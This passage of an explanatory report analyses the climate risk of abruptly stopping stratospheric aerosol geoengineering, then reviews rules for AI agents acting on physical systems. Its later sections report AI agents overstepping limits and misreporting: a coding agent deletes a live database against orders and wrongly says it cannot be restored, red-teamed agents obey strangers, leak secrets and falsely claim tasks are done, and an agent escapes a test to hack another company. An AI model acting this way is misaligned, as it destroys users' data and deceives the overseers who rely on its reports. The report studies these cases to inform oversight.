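For the aerosol, a is about one year. For the surface, τ can be 6.3 years, the average across 11 climate models in *The impact of abrupt suspension of solar radiation management* (Jones, Haywood and colleagues, 2013). *Idealized modeling of stratospheric aerosol injection deployment scenarios with two non-cooperative actors* (Määttänen, Ravetta and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical value for C, 7.3 watt-years per square metre per degree. That makes k about 1.16, so masking 1 °C of warming requires cancelling about 1.2 watts per square metre. The table shows what happens when a programme of that size stops.

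| Time since stopping | Aerosol left | Masked warming returned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 78% | 0.005 °C |
| 6 months | 61% | 0.02 °C |
| 1 year | 37% | 0.06 °C |
| 2 years | 14% | 0.16 °C |
| 5 years | Under 1% | 0.46 °C |
| 10 years | Almost none | 0.76 °C |

Human activity has recently been warming the planet by about 0.25 °C a decade. In the first decade after a stop, the masked warming alone would return three times as fast. Continuing emissions would add new warming, bringing the total to about 1 °C in ten years, four times the current rate. Warming would be fastest just over two years after the stop, when the masked warming would be returning at 0.11 °C a year.

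The result depends moderately on the response time. Response times in the 11 models varied by about two years either side of the average, which gives warming of 0.66 to 0.87 °C in the first decade.

The model also warms too slowly at first because it uses a single response time, although air and land warm faster than the ocean. Parker and Irvine cite estimates that after a sudden change in heating, about a quarter of the final warming occurs within a year, half within a decade and three-quarters within a century. By those estimates, about 0.1 °C would return in the first year instead of 0.06 °C. The first decade would bring about 0.5 °C, which is less than in the table because the estimates are fractions of a final temperature that the deep ocean takes centuries to reach.

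If the flights resume at their old rate after exactly one year, the cooling in the simple model falls by at most 11% before it recovers. A more detailed study, *Emulating inconsistencies in stratospheric aerosol injection*, put the loss at 20%, according to SRM360's *What Is Termination Shock?* Either way, a one-year gap causes noticeable warming but no termination shock.

### What the larger simulations found

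Jones and colleagues compared 11 full climate models running the same experiment. Carbon dioxide rose by 1% a year from its pre-industrial level, and the modellers dimmed the simulated sun just enough to cancel the warming. After 50 years, the planet was about 1.2 °C cooler than in matching runs without the dimming. They then restored full sunlight at once and ran the models for 20 more years.

In the decade after dimming stopped, temperature rose on average 4.1 times as fast as in the runs without dimming, with individual models ranging from 2.4 to 7 times. Global rainfall increased 6.9 times as fast. Arctic sea ice was lost faster in all five models with usable data. Warming was fastest over land and at high latitudes. The models gave conflicting results on whether plant growth would speed up or slow down, and their results were much less consistent for regional rainfall than for temperature.

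The design was deliberately artificial. It dimmed the sun instead of simulating aerosol, so it leaves out the aerosol's gradual decline and the warming starts slightly too early. It also leaves out how aerosol affects the ozone layer and how the choice of flight routes affects rainfall.

Faster warming is a particular problem for wildlife. As the climate warms, the conditions that suit a species move, usually towards the poles or uphill, and a species that cannot keep up may die out locally. SRM360 reports a study that simulated injecting 5 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year from 2020 to 2070 and then stopping abruptly. After the stop, species would have to move almost three times as fast as under moderate warming without geoengineering. On land, suitable temperatures moved at a median speed of about 10 km a year over the next decade, while animals have lately shifted their ranges by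 less than 2 km a year on average.

These speeds measure how fast suitable conditions move, not how many species would die out. An animal living well below the highest temperature it can bear could stay put for a while. But many tropical species already live near their limit, and on flat land or in the open ocean they would have to travel a long way to find somewhere cooler.

Researchers have since begun to study single regions and uncoordinated deployment. *Impacts of stratospheric aerosol injection geoengineering deployment and termination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines extreme heat and rainfall in China. Määttänen and colleagues used a much simpler climate model to simulate two actors who each released aerosol without consulting the other. The climate stayed fairly steady as long as both continued. When they stopped and restarted, the temperature swung and they missed their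 targets, although in some cases one actor could rely on the other's releases.

### The case that a shock is unlikely

Most simulations stop the programme instantly and for good. Parker and Irvine object that this shows how bad a termination shock could be but not how likely it is. In their analysis, a shock occurs only if the programme is masking a lot of warming, stops suddenly, and stays off for many months.

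How much masking can safely be stopped at once depends on how fast a warming people will accept. Parker and Irvine adopt a suggested limit of 0.2 °C of extra warming per decade. They expect about half the masked warming to return in the first decade, so a programme masking up to about 0.4 °C could stop overnight without exceeding the limit. With the faster response in the simple model above, the figure drops to about 0.26 °C. In either case, the operators of a new programme could learn about side effects for a time and still stop safely, which preserves some of the option value of waiting.

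For larger programmes, the argument depends on the buffer time between stopping and the start of serious harm. Parker and Irvine estimate that this is several months for stratospheric aerosol. For marine cloud brightening it would be only weeks, because the salt is gone within days and only the slow warming of land and sea then delays the harm.

Someone then has to resume the releases within the buffer time. Parker and Irvine argue that several countries could afford to keep spare equipment and that all of them would have a strong reason to use it. They compare this spare equipment to hospitals' backup generators and to the European, Chinese and Russian satellite navigation systems that duplicate the American one.

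The spare aircraft would have to exist already, because no manufacturer could design and deliver a fleet of such specialised planes in a few months. The country holding the spares would also need trained crews, airfields and a stock of material.

### Attack, disaster and political decision

Parker and Irvine trace how three kinds of event could lead to a shock and where someone could interrupt each of them.

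An attacker would have to disable most of a fleet of hundreds of aircraft, probably based at many airfields around the world. Guards like those at nuclear plants would make this harder, as would spreading the fleet more widely. Even a successful attack would cause no shock if the owners repaired the system or another country's spare fleet took over in time. Parker and Irvine acknowledge that a cyberattack might disable the whole system at once. In that case, dispersing the aircraft would not help much, and the spare fleet would have to run on different software.

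A natural disaster, war or economic collapse could leave the country running the programme unable to continue. If the damage were confined to one region, a country elsewhere could take over. Parker and Irvine calculate how large an economic collapse would have to be, assuming the programme costs $50 billion in its first year, including the equipment. This would exceed 1% of the combined output of the world's 20 largest economies only if that output fell by more than 90%. China or the United States could each lose 70% of its output and still pay for the whole programme with less than 1% of what remained. By comparison, the Second World War reduced Europe's output by 21%. Parker and Irvine accept that a global nuclear war, an asteroid strike or an extreme pandemic could defeat all these precautions.

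The third possibility is that a government decides to stop. Its leaders would have to prefer a sudden end to every alternative, including a slow one or a different kind of aerosol. They would also have to prevent every other capable country from continuing. Parker and Irvine compare them with people who opposed a nuclear power station near their homes, few of whom would want to close it by causing a meltdown. To reduce the pressure for a sudden stop, Parker and Irvine recommend wide agreement before deployment, compensation for those it harms, and a slow start with close monitoring, so that people notice serious side effects while stopping is still safe.

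If several powerful states can each keep the cooling going, everyone is protected from a termination shock, but a poor country whose rains have failed because of the programme can't end it. Parker and Irvine acknowledge this as a problem of justice.

### When the disaster also removes the backup

Parker and Irvine's argument assumes that somebody will still be able to resume the flights after the disaster. Tang and Kemp (2021), in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, deny this for the worst events. Their best example is a solar storm at least as strong as that of 1859, the most severe on record. It could cut off electricity for months and damage satellites, aircraft electronics and communications in many countries at once. The programme and its backups would probably rely on the same kinds of equipment, so spreading them around the world would give little protection.

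A nuclear war could be worse. Soot in the atmosphere would add to the aerosol's cooling, and then both effects would fade. Survivors would face a severe cold spell followed by rapid warming, while governments dealt with hunger and wrecked infrastructure. Parker and Irvine accept that termination shock could compound such a disaster, but point out that the failure of other systems the world already depends on, such as farming and health care, would do the same.

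Tang and Kemp cite estimates from 0.46% to 20.3% for the chance of a major solar storm over roughly the next decade. If each decade had the same independent chance, a 50-year programme would have a 2% to 68% chance of experiencing at least one. They also cite a model's estimate of a 0.9% annual chance of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia. Neither event would necessarily end the programme permanently.

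Tang and Kemp concede that only a "true, dramatic, global calamity" could both disable a large programme and prevent countries from restarting it for several years. Most of Parker and Irvine's argument about ordinary disasters therefore still holds. But after such a calamity, the warming that a large programme had masked would return when people were least able to cope. No amount of spare equipment would fully solve this problem, but a smaller programme would, because less warming would return.

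### Whether states would use what they have

In *The Panglossian politics of the geoclique*, the philosopher Catriona McKinnon disputes the assumption that countries with the means and a strong motive would keep the system safe. She points out that governments have had strong reasons to cut emissions for decades, and could afford to, but have not done enough, so being able to pay for the right policy is a poor guide to whether a government will adopt it.

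She also questions the precautions one by one. Spreading the work over many countries protects the programme only if each can do the whole job. If one country makes the drones and another the nozzles, an earthquake in either could stop the programme. Aircraft, factories and supply chains in several countries are also harder to guard than fixed sites, and someone would have to inspect the guards. All of this would require governments and companies to trust each other for decades.

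Backup fleets could make matters worse. A country with its own fleet would gain great power over the climate if the main programme failed, so rivals might race to build fleets and sabotage each other's. McKinnon concludes that planning should start from the worst cases. She argues that when the possible loss is massive and a known mechanism could cause it, governments need not work out the exact probability before taking precautions.

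The comparison with emission cuts is somewhat unfair to Parker and Irvine. One country cannot stop climate change by cutting its own emissions, but a country with a spare fleet could resume the cooling alone and protect itself by doing so. The danger would also be only months away. McKinnon's point about supply chains is harder to answer, because industries often save money by making each part in only one place. The sabotage scenario is more speculative. A saboteur would have to be confident of taking over the cooling before its own climate suffered, and would risk war with the country it attacked.

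### How rare a failure would have to be

Parker and Irvine conclude that a termination shock is unlikely and therefore much less of a risk than people assume. But an unlikely event can still be a large risk if it does enough damage. Estrada, Bastien-Olvera and colleagues (2026) challenge that inference in *Economic assessment of SRM under socio-political and geophysical tipping dynamics*, arguing that earlier economic studies underestimated the damage because they considered how warm the planet becomes but not how fast it warms. Rapid warming might push ice sheets, ocean currents or ecosystems into changes that a slower rise to the same temperature would not cause.

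Their model gives the chance of such a catastrophe as

ω = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2(δ − 8)))

Here δ is the rate of warming divided by a "safe" rate of 0.015 °C a year. The chance is 50% at eight times the safe rate and almost 100% at eleven times. Once the risk has risen, it stays high for the rest of the century. A full catastrophe at 3 °C of warming would cost about a quarter of the world's output.

Estrada and colleagues then estimated the highest yearly chance of abrupt, permanent failure at which a programme would still do more good than harm. If the world made no effort to cut emissions, the limit was generally about 0.5% a year, though it rose to 4.5% if the masked warming took 20 years to return. Over a century, a 0.5% yearly chance adds up to about a 40% chance of at least one failure, and a 1% yearly chance adds up to 64%.

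Losses were greatest when the yearly probability of failure was between about 0.5% and 4%. More frequent failures would tend to end the programme before it masked much warming, and rarer ones might never happen. The results were much better when the programme was small and emissions fell early. Geoengineering increased the total risk in fewer than 10% of the combinations tested with 0.3 °C of cooling and emission cuts from 2030, compared with about 96% with 2 °C of cooling and no cuts.

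Estrada and colleagues call their numbers illustrative, and their formula is very sensitive to the warming rate used. In the 1 °C example, including the continuing warming from emissions, warming in the fastest year is about nine times the safe rate, which gives a 91% chance of catastrophe. Averaged over the first decade, the rate is 6.7 times the safe one, and the chance drops to 7%. The evidence isn't good enough to choose between these figures.

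The dispute therefore depends partly on the yearly chance that an interruption becomes permanent. Estrada and colleagues test values from 0 to 10% rather than calculating one, and expect the chance to be very small but above zero. They also argue that a chance low enough to make a programme worthwhile would be very hard to achieve, because a world that turns to geoengineering after failing to cut emissions probably has weak international institutions. Parker and Irvine give no figure either, but on the 2026 model their optimism would require a yearly chance below about 0.5% for a large programme without emission cuts. Accidental nuclear war alone would exceed that limit if its estimated yearly chance of 0.9% is right and such a war ended the programme.

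Some economic models don't account for spare equipment. *The Geoengineering Put* (2026), which studies how the danger might affect asset prices, assumes a constant chance of termination and that nobody restarts the programme. Damage grows with the amount of masked warming, so ending a young programme does little harm. Ruling out a restart is a useful simplification for finance, but it assumes the answer to the question that Parker and Irvine raised.

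### Three conditions for a termination shock

The same pattern can occur outside the climate. A termination shock needs three conditions:

1. The intervention hides a problem that keeps growing.
2. Its effect fades much faster than the hidden problem would go away.
3. Nobody can replace it within the buffer time.

Drained farmland is an older example. Peat shrinks as it dries, so the land keeps sinking and the pumps have to hold back more water than when they started. If the pumps stop, the water can return within days or weeks. This is an inconvenience for a farmer who has a spare pump and fuel, but a farmer without them may lose the farm. The same can happen with any physical system, including one that depends on an AI operator.

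Other climate interventions meet the conditions to different degrees. When a company stops removing carbon dioxide from the air, the carbon it has already stored stays stored unless it leaks. The same is true of carbon that has reached the deep ocean through iron fertilisation. Carbon dioxide builds up again at its ordinary rate, but no hidden warming returns at once. Methane removal falls between carbon removal and aerosol injection, because methane lasts only about a decade in the air and its concentration would climb back over a similar period. *Atmospheric Methane Removal as a Third Climate Intervention* (2026) compares scenarios in which each of the three is phased out over five years, starting in 2050, 2060 or 2070.

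A termination shock takes longer to be felt than an ordinary outage, and its size depends more on how long the system has been running. SRM360 notes that people feel a power cut almost immediately, whereas an interruption to geoengineering would have little effect on the climate for months. A power cut is also about as bad whether the grid has run for five years or fifty, apart from people's growing dependence on electricity. Stopping an aerosol programme might cause barely measurable warming after five years but could cause a disaster after fifty. The delay gives operators time to act, but it may also hide the urgency, because the first few months would look harmless.

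Political lock-in is a separate obstacle to stopping, in which a programme's makers, crews and beneficiaries block even a safe ending. It would disappear if they all changed their minds, but the masked warming would remain. The two obstacles can reinforce each other, since a lobby that wants the flights to continue could truthfully warn that a sudden stop would be dangerous. That danger would not justify continuing forever, because operators can also stop gradually.

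### Phasing out slowly

In a phase-out, operators reduce the releases step by step so that the masked warming returns at a tolerable speed. Parker and Irvine take 0.2 °C a decade as the limit, which is about the fastest warming in an optimistic scenario with deep emission cuts. At that speed, 1 °C of masked warming takes 50 years to return.

The table applies this to a programme that releases 10 million tonnes a year on 1,800 flights a day, the Royal Society's figures for 1 °C of cooling. Each year, the operators cut releases by 2% of the original amount. The last column comes from the simple model above and assumes that greenhouse gases cause no new warming in the meantime.

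| Year | Material released per year | Flights per day | Masked warming returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 million tonnes | 1,800 | 0 °C |
| 10 | 8 million tonnes | 1,440 | 0.08 °C |
| 20 | 6 million tonnes | 1,080 | 0.26 °C |
| 30 | 4 million tonnes | 720 | 0.46 °C |
| 40 | 2 million tonnes | 360 | 0.65 °C |
| 50 | None | None | 0.85 °C |
| 60 | None | None | 0.97 °C |

The temperature lags about seven years behind the cuts, so some warming comes after the last flight. No decade warms by more than the 0.2 °C limit.

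A phase-out over a few years would achieve much less. If the operators reduced the flights to zero over five years, 0.63 °C of warming would still return in the first decade, compared with 0.76 °C after a sudden stop. The difference is small because the climate takes longer than five years to respond.

The 50-year schedule works only if emissions have fallen far enough to stop new warming. Let M be the masked warming, r the fastest total warming that people will accept and g the warming that greenhouse gases are still adding, with both rates per decade. The number of decades needed is roughly

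M ÷ (r − g)

With M at 1 °C, r at 0.2 and g at zero, the phase-out takes five decades. If g is 0.1, it takes ten. At today's rate of about 0.25, it can never finish, because the operators would have to keep adding aerosol to hold the total warming to 0.2 °C a decade. If they raised the limit to 0.5 °C a decade, the phase-out would take four decades, but Parker and Irvine note that people generally regard that rate as dangerous.

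A phase-out could also fail abruptly before it is finished. If the chance of abrupt failure is 0.5% a year, the chance of at least one failure in 50 years is 22%. A later failure would do less harm, since by year 30 the remaining flights would provide only 40% of the original cooling. Until the phase-out ended, the operators would still need guards, spare aircraft and a country willing to take over.

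## Rules that already apply to AI agents acting on physical systems

Environmental laws apply to a project whether people or software run it. A company that lets an AI agent order aerosol flights has the same duties as one whose employees order them. Some newer rules apply to the AI system itself, but as of December 2026, most of them are voluntary, have not taken effect, or cover the release of a model rather than what an agent later does to equipment. California's permits for driverless cars are the main exception.

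### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets strict requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity.

The developer of such a system must identify the risks it poses to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them throughout the system's life, and design the system so that people can oversee it. Under Article 14 (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), the people in charge must be able to disregard or reverse the system's output, and to stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it "to a halt in a safe state". The Act's preamble adds that, where appropriate, the system should have built-in limits that it cannot override. For example, a dosing pump at a waterworks could have a maximum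 rate that the agent cannot raise.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for infrastructure, the National Law Review reported. For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery, they now start on 2 August 2028.

A system already in use on 2 December 2027 stays exempt unless its design changes significantly, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's briefing *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make their existing systems comply. A private utility could therefore install a grid agent in 2027 and run it for years outside the Act. Developers replace the models behind their agents every few months, so how long the exemption lasts depends largely on whether a new model counts as a significant design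 change.

The scope is also narrow. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission reads the Act, though they do not bind the courts. The Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. As McCann FitzGerald summarises the draft, an infrastructure system is high-risk only if it meets three conditions:

1. Its intended use is as a safety component, which means that it directly protects the infrastructure from physical harm.
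2. It helps to run one of the listed kinds of infrastructure.
3. The organisation using it is a "critical entity", a status that national governments assign under a separate directive.

The same software is therefore high-risk at one water company and not at another, depending on whether the government has designated the company.

The first condition excludes many systems that affect physical equipment. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of draft examples, counts software that adjusts traffic lights and software that predicts sewage overflows into drinking water as high-risk. It excludes a system that warns a grid's control room of a coming outage, because the people there decide what to do. It also excludes a system that forecasts imbalances between supply and demand every 15 minutes. The Commission accepts that errors in these forecasts could affect grid stability,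 but sees no direct link between the system and the harm.

On this reading, the high-risk rules mostly don't cover an AI agent that only advises. That is reasonable when the human operator has time to think and other sources of information, but less reasonable when the operator routinely accepts the agent's recommendations and has only two minutes to consider the next one.

Some agents that operate equipment may also fall outside the rules, because the draft excludes systems that optimise performance, efficiency or cost without protecting anything directly. An agent that chooses which power stations run, to keep costs down, might fit that description even though its mistakes could cause a blackout. However, the Commission classes traffic-light control as high-risk partly because a malfunction could cause accidents, and a court could apply the same reasoning to the power stations. According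 to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft also covers agents that coordinate linked actions, if those actions serve a high-risk purpose. A developer therefore could not avoid the rules simply by dividing the work among several agents.

Under the 2024 text on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, the developer of a high-risk infrastructure system checks its own compliance and needs no approval from an official or from the outside body that some biometric systems need. The developer must repeat the check after a substantial modification, but for systems that keep learning, changes it described in advance do not count as substantial modifications. The Commission can bring in outside assessors later if self-checking works badly. The 2024 text also exempts infrastructure systems from the fundamental rights impact assessment that some other high-risk systems need before use.

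Under the Act, irreversibility matters more after an accident. The definition of a serious incident includes a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, which the developer must report to the authorities within two days of becoming aware of it.

### Voluntary guidance

Singapore has gone further than the EU in making reversibility part of the assessment. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published in January 2026 and updated in May, lists reversibility among the factors that determine how much harm an agent's mistake would do. An agent that books a meeting at the wrong time can move it, but an email to another company is hard to take back. IMDA adds that an action may be hard to reverse if it creates obligations, such as a contract or a sale.

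IMDA recommends that a person approve irreversible actions in advance, and that the system refuse by default when the approver is unreachable. It prefers controls in the surrounding software to written instructions, which an agent may not retain, as apparently happened when Summer Yue's agent began deleting her emails. It also advises organisations to track how often reviewers reject proposals and how long they take to decide. These measures can help identify reviewers who approve everything within seconds and are probably not reading the proposals.

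In one of the framework's case studies, Dayos, a Singapore automation company, scored each type of request to its IT department on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, were minor and fully reversible. An AI agent handles these alone, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent finds the problem and proposes a fix, but an engineer must approve it. The agent does not handle the last 10%, which includes security changes.

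A water company could sort its work in the same way. An agent might write maintenance schedules on its own and propose changes to chemical doses, but have no access to the floodgates. The weakness is that the company grades its own actions. Scoring actions by type can also miss the combined effect of many small orders, just as assessing aerosol flights one at a time would.

IMDA's examples of irreversible actions are all digital: deleting data, sending messages and making payments. Payments still matter for physical projects, because an agent without machinery has to pay contractors. If a person had to approve every payment, the agent could not charter an aircraft unnoticed. Compliance with IMDA's framework is voluntary, although organisations remain legally responsible for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic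 AI*.

The guidance that deals most directly with physical equipment comes from cybersecurity agencies. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, from seven countries in all, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical processes, such as the valves in a treatment works.

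CISA and its partners write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such places, because they are not reliable enough and sometimes invent information. The agencies recommend limiting how much any AI controls equipment without a person involved, because problems can escalate before operators notice. Every AI-enabled process should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. Manual control only works if staff still know how to run the plant by hand, and the agencies warn that people lose this skill when they rely on AI.

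The agencies also prefer systems that send plant data out to the AI without giving it a standing connection back into the plant. This roughly matches current practice as they describe it, in which simple predictive models run close to the machinery and language models mostly work on the business side, sometimes with data exported from the plant. An agent kept on the business side can recommend opening a valve but can't open it. The document ends with a notice that everything in it is voluntary.

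The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose standards companies often adopt voluntarily, announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) lists the initiative's priorities as agents' identity, authorisation and security. Such standards could let a chemical supplier check which agent had placed an order and on whose behalf, but they would not determine whether the order needed anyone else's approval.

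### Bills in the US Congress

Three proposals in Congress would add binding federal rules, but none was law as of 4 December 2026. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones, without overriding stronger state laws.

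- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

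These proposals mainly concern the model. Under the MONITOR Act, a regulator would decide whether a company could release a model, but a utility might connect that model to a pumping station a year later. Evaluators could test whether the model tends to act recklessly, but they could not assess a river or grid that nobody had yet proposed to connect it to.

The SAFE AI Act's liability rule comes closest to covering physical actions, because it would apply to anything the model did after release. It would give developers a reason to be careful, but it depends on someone proving what caused the damage and on the developer being able to pay. Neither is plausible for a failed monsoon, though both are for a flooded street.

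### California's permits for driverless cars

California requires companies to get approval before they operate self-driving cars on public roads. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company's cars may drive, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them. The DMV has issued permits for testing with a safety driver since 2014 and for driverless cars since 2018.

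| DMV permit | What it allows | Main evidence the company provides |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | Road tests with a trained person ready to take over | Earlier tests under controlled conditions, a driver training programme, $5 million of insurance or equivalent |
| Driverless testing | Road tests with nobody at the wheel | Tests in conditions like those planned, a remote link to the car, a plan for police and firefighters, notice to local authorities |
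| Deployment | Use by the public | A summary of test results, including collisions, and certification that the car obeys traffic law and cannot drive itself outside its approved conditions |

The approved conditions form an operating envelope, the limits within which an operator may act without new approval. The deployment permit that the DMV gave the robotaxi company Cruise in 2021 allowed driverless service only in parts of San Francisco, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles per hour, and in weather no worse than light rain or fog. A company that wants to operate for longer hours or in another city has to apply again.

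In August 2023 the Public Utilities Commission let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. City officials had objected that the cars were getting in the way of fire engines. A week later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and the company agreed.

The serious accident happened on 2 October, when a car with a human driver struck a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and then stopped. The Cruise software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, for which it was programmed to pull over, and the car dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. Pulling over is usually the cautious response to a crash, but here it caused some of the harm.

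On 24 October the DMV immediately suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits but left in place its permit for testing with a safety driver. The DMV's main reasons were that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise had not shown it footage of the dragging when they met the day after the accident. Later, a law firm that Cruise hired found that employees had tried to play the whole video over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise corrected the software in 950 cars and later paid $1.5 million to the federal road-safety regulator and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report. Its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

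Because the company operated under permits, the DMV could withdraw them, and it did so within about three weeks. The permit requirement had not exposed the fault beforehand, because no test had included that unusual sequence of events. The DMV also relied heavily on the company's account of what had happened.

Testing alone would have taken hundreds of millions of miles to show that the cars were safe. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of American drivers. After n miles with no deaths, the 95% upper limit on the death rate is about 3/n. This limit falls to the rate they used for American drivers, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, when n is about 275 million. Waymo's cars passed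 100 million driverless miles in 2025. Regulators therefore have to approve the cars before the proof is complete, and keep monitoring them afterwards.

The system is still in place in 2026, and Waymo carries paying passengers under it in the San Francisco and Los Angeles areas. Police had no driver to ticket when an empty car broke a traffic rule, but since July 2026 a state law has let them issue a notice to the company, which must pass it on to the DMV. In 2025, the DMV proposed setting minimum test distances for each stage and opening the permits to heavy trucks.

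### What agents have destroyed so far

The best-known losses caused by agents built on language models are digital. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's agent and had told it to make no more changes. The agent still deleted the live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies, and then wrongly said the data could not be restored. Lemkin restored it. In response, Replit separated development databases from live ones.

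That same month Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent, to move some experimental files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent did not check whether it had worked. It moved each file to the same non-existent destination, so each overwrote the one before, and the agent could not find the files afterwards. Checking that the folder existed would have prevented the loss, though the files were of little value.

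In February 2026, the Financial Times reported a third case, in which Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused a 13-hour outage of a commercial service two months earlier by deleting and rebuilding a computing environment. Amazon blamed an employee's overly broad access permissions and said the outage affected only a cost-tracking tool in one region. Both explanations can be true, because an agent can delete only what someone has given it the access to delete.

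*Agents of Chaos* describes a deliberate search for such failures. Shapira and colleagues ran six agents on isolated virtual machines, with their own email accounts, lasting memory and almost unrestricted use of the machine, and 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave. The paper describes eleven cases in which they succeeded, with agents obeying strangers, disclosing private information or taking destructive actions. In one case, an agent that was supposed to protect a secret had no tool for deleting the email that contained it. The agent disabled its whole email program instead, and nobody properly verified that the secret was gone.

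In several cases, the agents reported finishing a task when they had not. A supervisor of a physical system who read only the agent's report would not know that the task was unfinished. CISA's advice to check AI output against other sensors is a sensible response.

The study can't show how common such failures are, because the researchers were looking for weaknesses and one example is enough to prove that a weakness exists. Shapira and colleagues also describe five attempts that the agents resisted. The models are now several generations old. The agents usually waited for detailed instructions and seldom acted on their own initiative, which is some evidence that those models wouldn't start a large project unasked. All the damage stayed inside the test environment.

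The Cruise accident is the clearest physical case here, though it involved specialised driving software, not a language model. Most of the digital cases in which someone had a copy of the earlier state ended well.

### Large actions that need no AI-specific approval

The table lists some physical actions an agent could take or arrange, and shows whether a rule written for AI would require anyone outside the organisation to approve them first. The general laws in the last column apply to both people and agents.

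| Action | Outside approval under an AI-specific rule | General law |
|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi in California | Yes, from two state agencies | Traffic law |
| Adjusting traffic lights in the EU | No, the developer checks itself from December 2027 | Road-safety law |
| Advising a grid's control room | No | Electricity law |
| Switching a million heat pumps | No | Electricity law, depending on the country |
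| Ordering aerosol flights in the US | No | Ten days' notice to NOAA, bans in some states |
| Chartering a ship to spread iron | No | Dumping permits in some countries, screening under the high-seas treaty |

An action can be large without involving anything the EU would call critical infrastructure. Suppose a company's agent controls a million heat pumps, each using 3 kilowatts, to save its customers money. If it switched them all on at once, demand would jump by 3 gigawatts, the largest sudden imbalance the continental European grid keeps reserves to absorb. The company might not be a designated critical entity, and its software is meant to cut bills, not to protect the grid. In that case, the system would not be high-risk under the Commission's draft.

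The gap is widest when an agent starts an intervention itself. The EU classifies a system as high-risk based on its intended purpose, and the developer of an office assistant does not intend it for climate intervention. Anyone who gives an ordinary system a new, high-risk purpose takes on the developer's duties, but the list of high-risk uses does not include spraying aerosols into the stratosphere or adding iron to the ocean. An agent with a budget could hire contractors to do either, and the only prior checks would be those that already apply to people.

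## Reviewing an AI agent's plan before it acts

Rules for AI seldom require outside approval before an agent acts on a physical system. The obvious remedy is to require the kind of review that dams and refineries already face, but such a review works only under certain conditions. Human projects usually meet these conditions without anyone having to think about them.

### Six premises

A review before a project starts rests on six premises:

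1. Somebody identifiable proposes the project and answers for it.
2. The plan stays the same long enough for others to study it.
3. Specialists can forecast the main effects.
4. The proponent waits for the verdict.
5. The reviewer is independent of the proponent.
6. Somebody has the power to refuse.

The table tests each premise for an AI agent that advises, operates equipment or starts a project itself.

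| Premise | Adviser | Operator | Initiator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable proponent | Yes, whoever adopts the plan | Yes, whoever owns the equipment | Somebody set the goal, but may not know about the project |
| Stable plan | Yes, once people adopt a written version | No, though its limits can stay fixed | No |
| Forecastable effects | As for any project | Also depends on how the agent reacts to events | The same, and perhaps nobody has made a forecast |
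| Waits for the verdict | Yes, because people carry it out | Only if a lock on the equipment enforces it | Only if suppliers refuse to start |
| Independent reviewer | Doubtful if the reviewer uses the same AI | The same | The same |
| Power to refuse | As for any project | Yes, where the equipment needs a permit | Often nobody |

An adviser fits the existing procedure fairly well because people still have to adopt its plan and carry it out. Operators fit it less well, and initiators fit it least.

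An AI agent's actions usually have a proponent in law, even when no person chose the individual steps. In July 2026 an agent escaped from an internal OpenAI test and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It took roughly 17,600 actions over several days without a human directing each one. But DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, points out that OpenAI had told the system to pursue advanced hacking, reduced its tendency to refuse, and relied on containment that failed. The company could therefore be held responsible for the result. Human operators are also restrained by the fear of losing a job or a licence, but an agent has neither. Liability affects the agent only through what the company does beforehand, so naming a proponent is not enough to make the agent careful.

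The need for a stable plan has drawn the sharpest criticism. Hyperdimensional's *Impact Assessments are the Wrong Way to Regulate Frontier AI* criticizes state laws that require businesses to assess whether their AI might discriminate. A bank can describe in advance what its loan-scoring software will do, but a dentist trying out a general-purpose assistant would have to file a plan for using it before learning what it can do. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) uses environmental impact statements as a model for documenting AI systems, but argues that the documents must change as the system does. Updates keep readers informed, but if the document changes a week after an authority approves it, it is unclear what the authority has approved.

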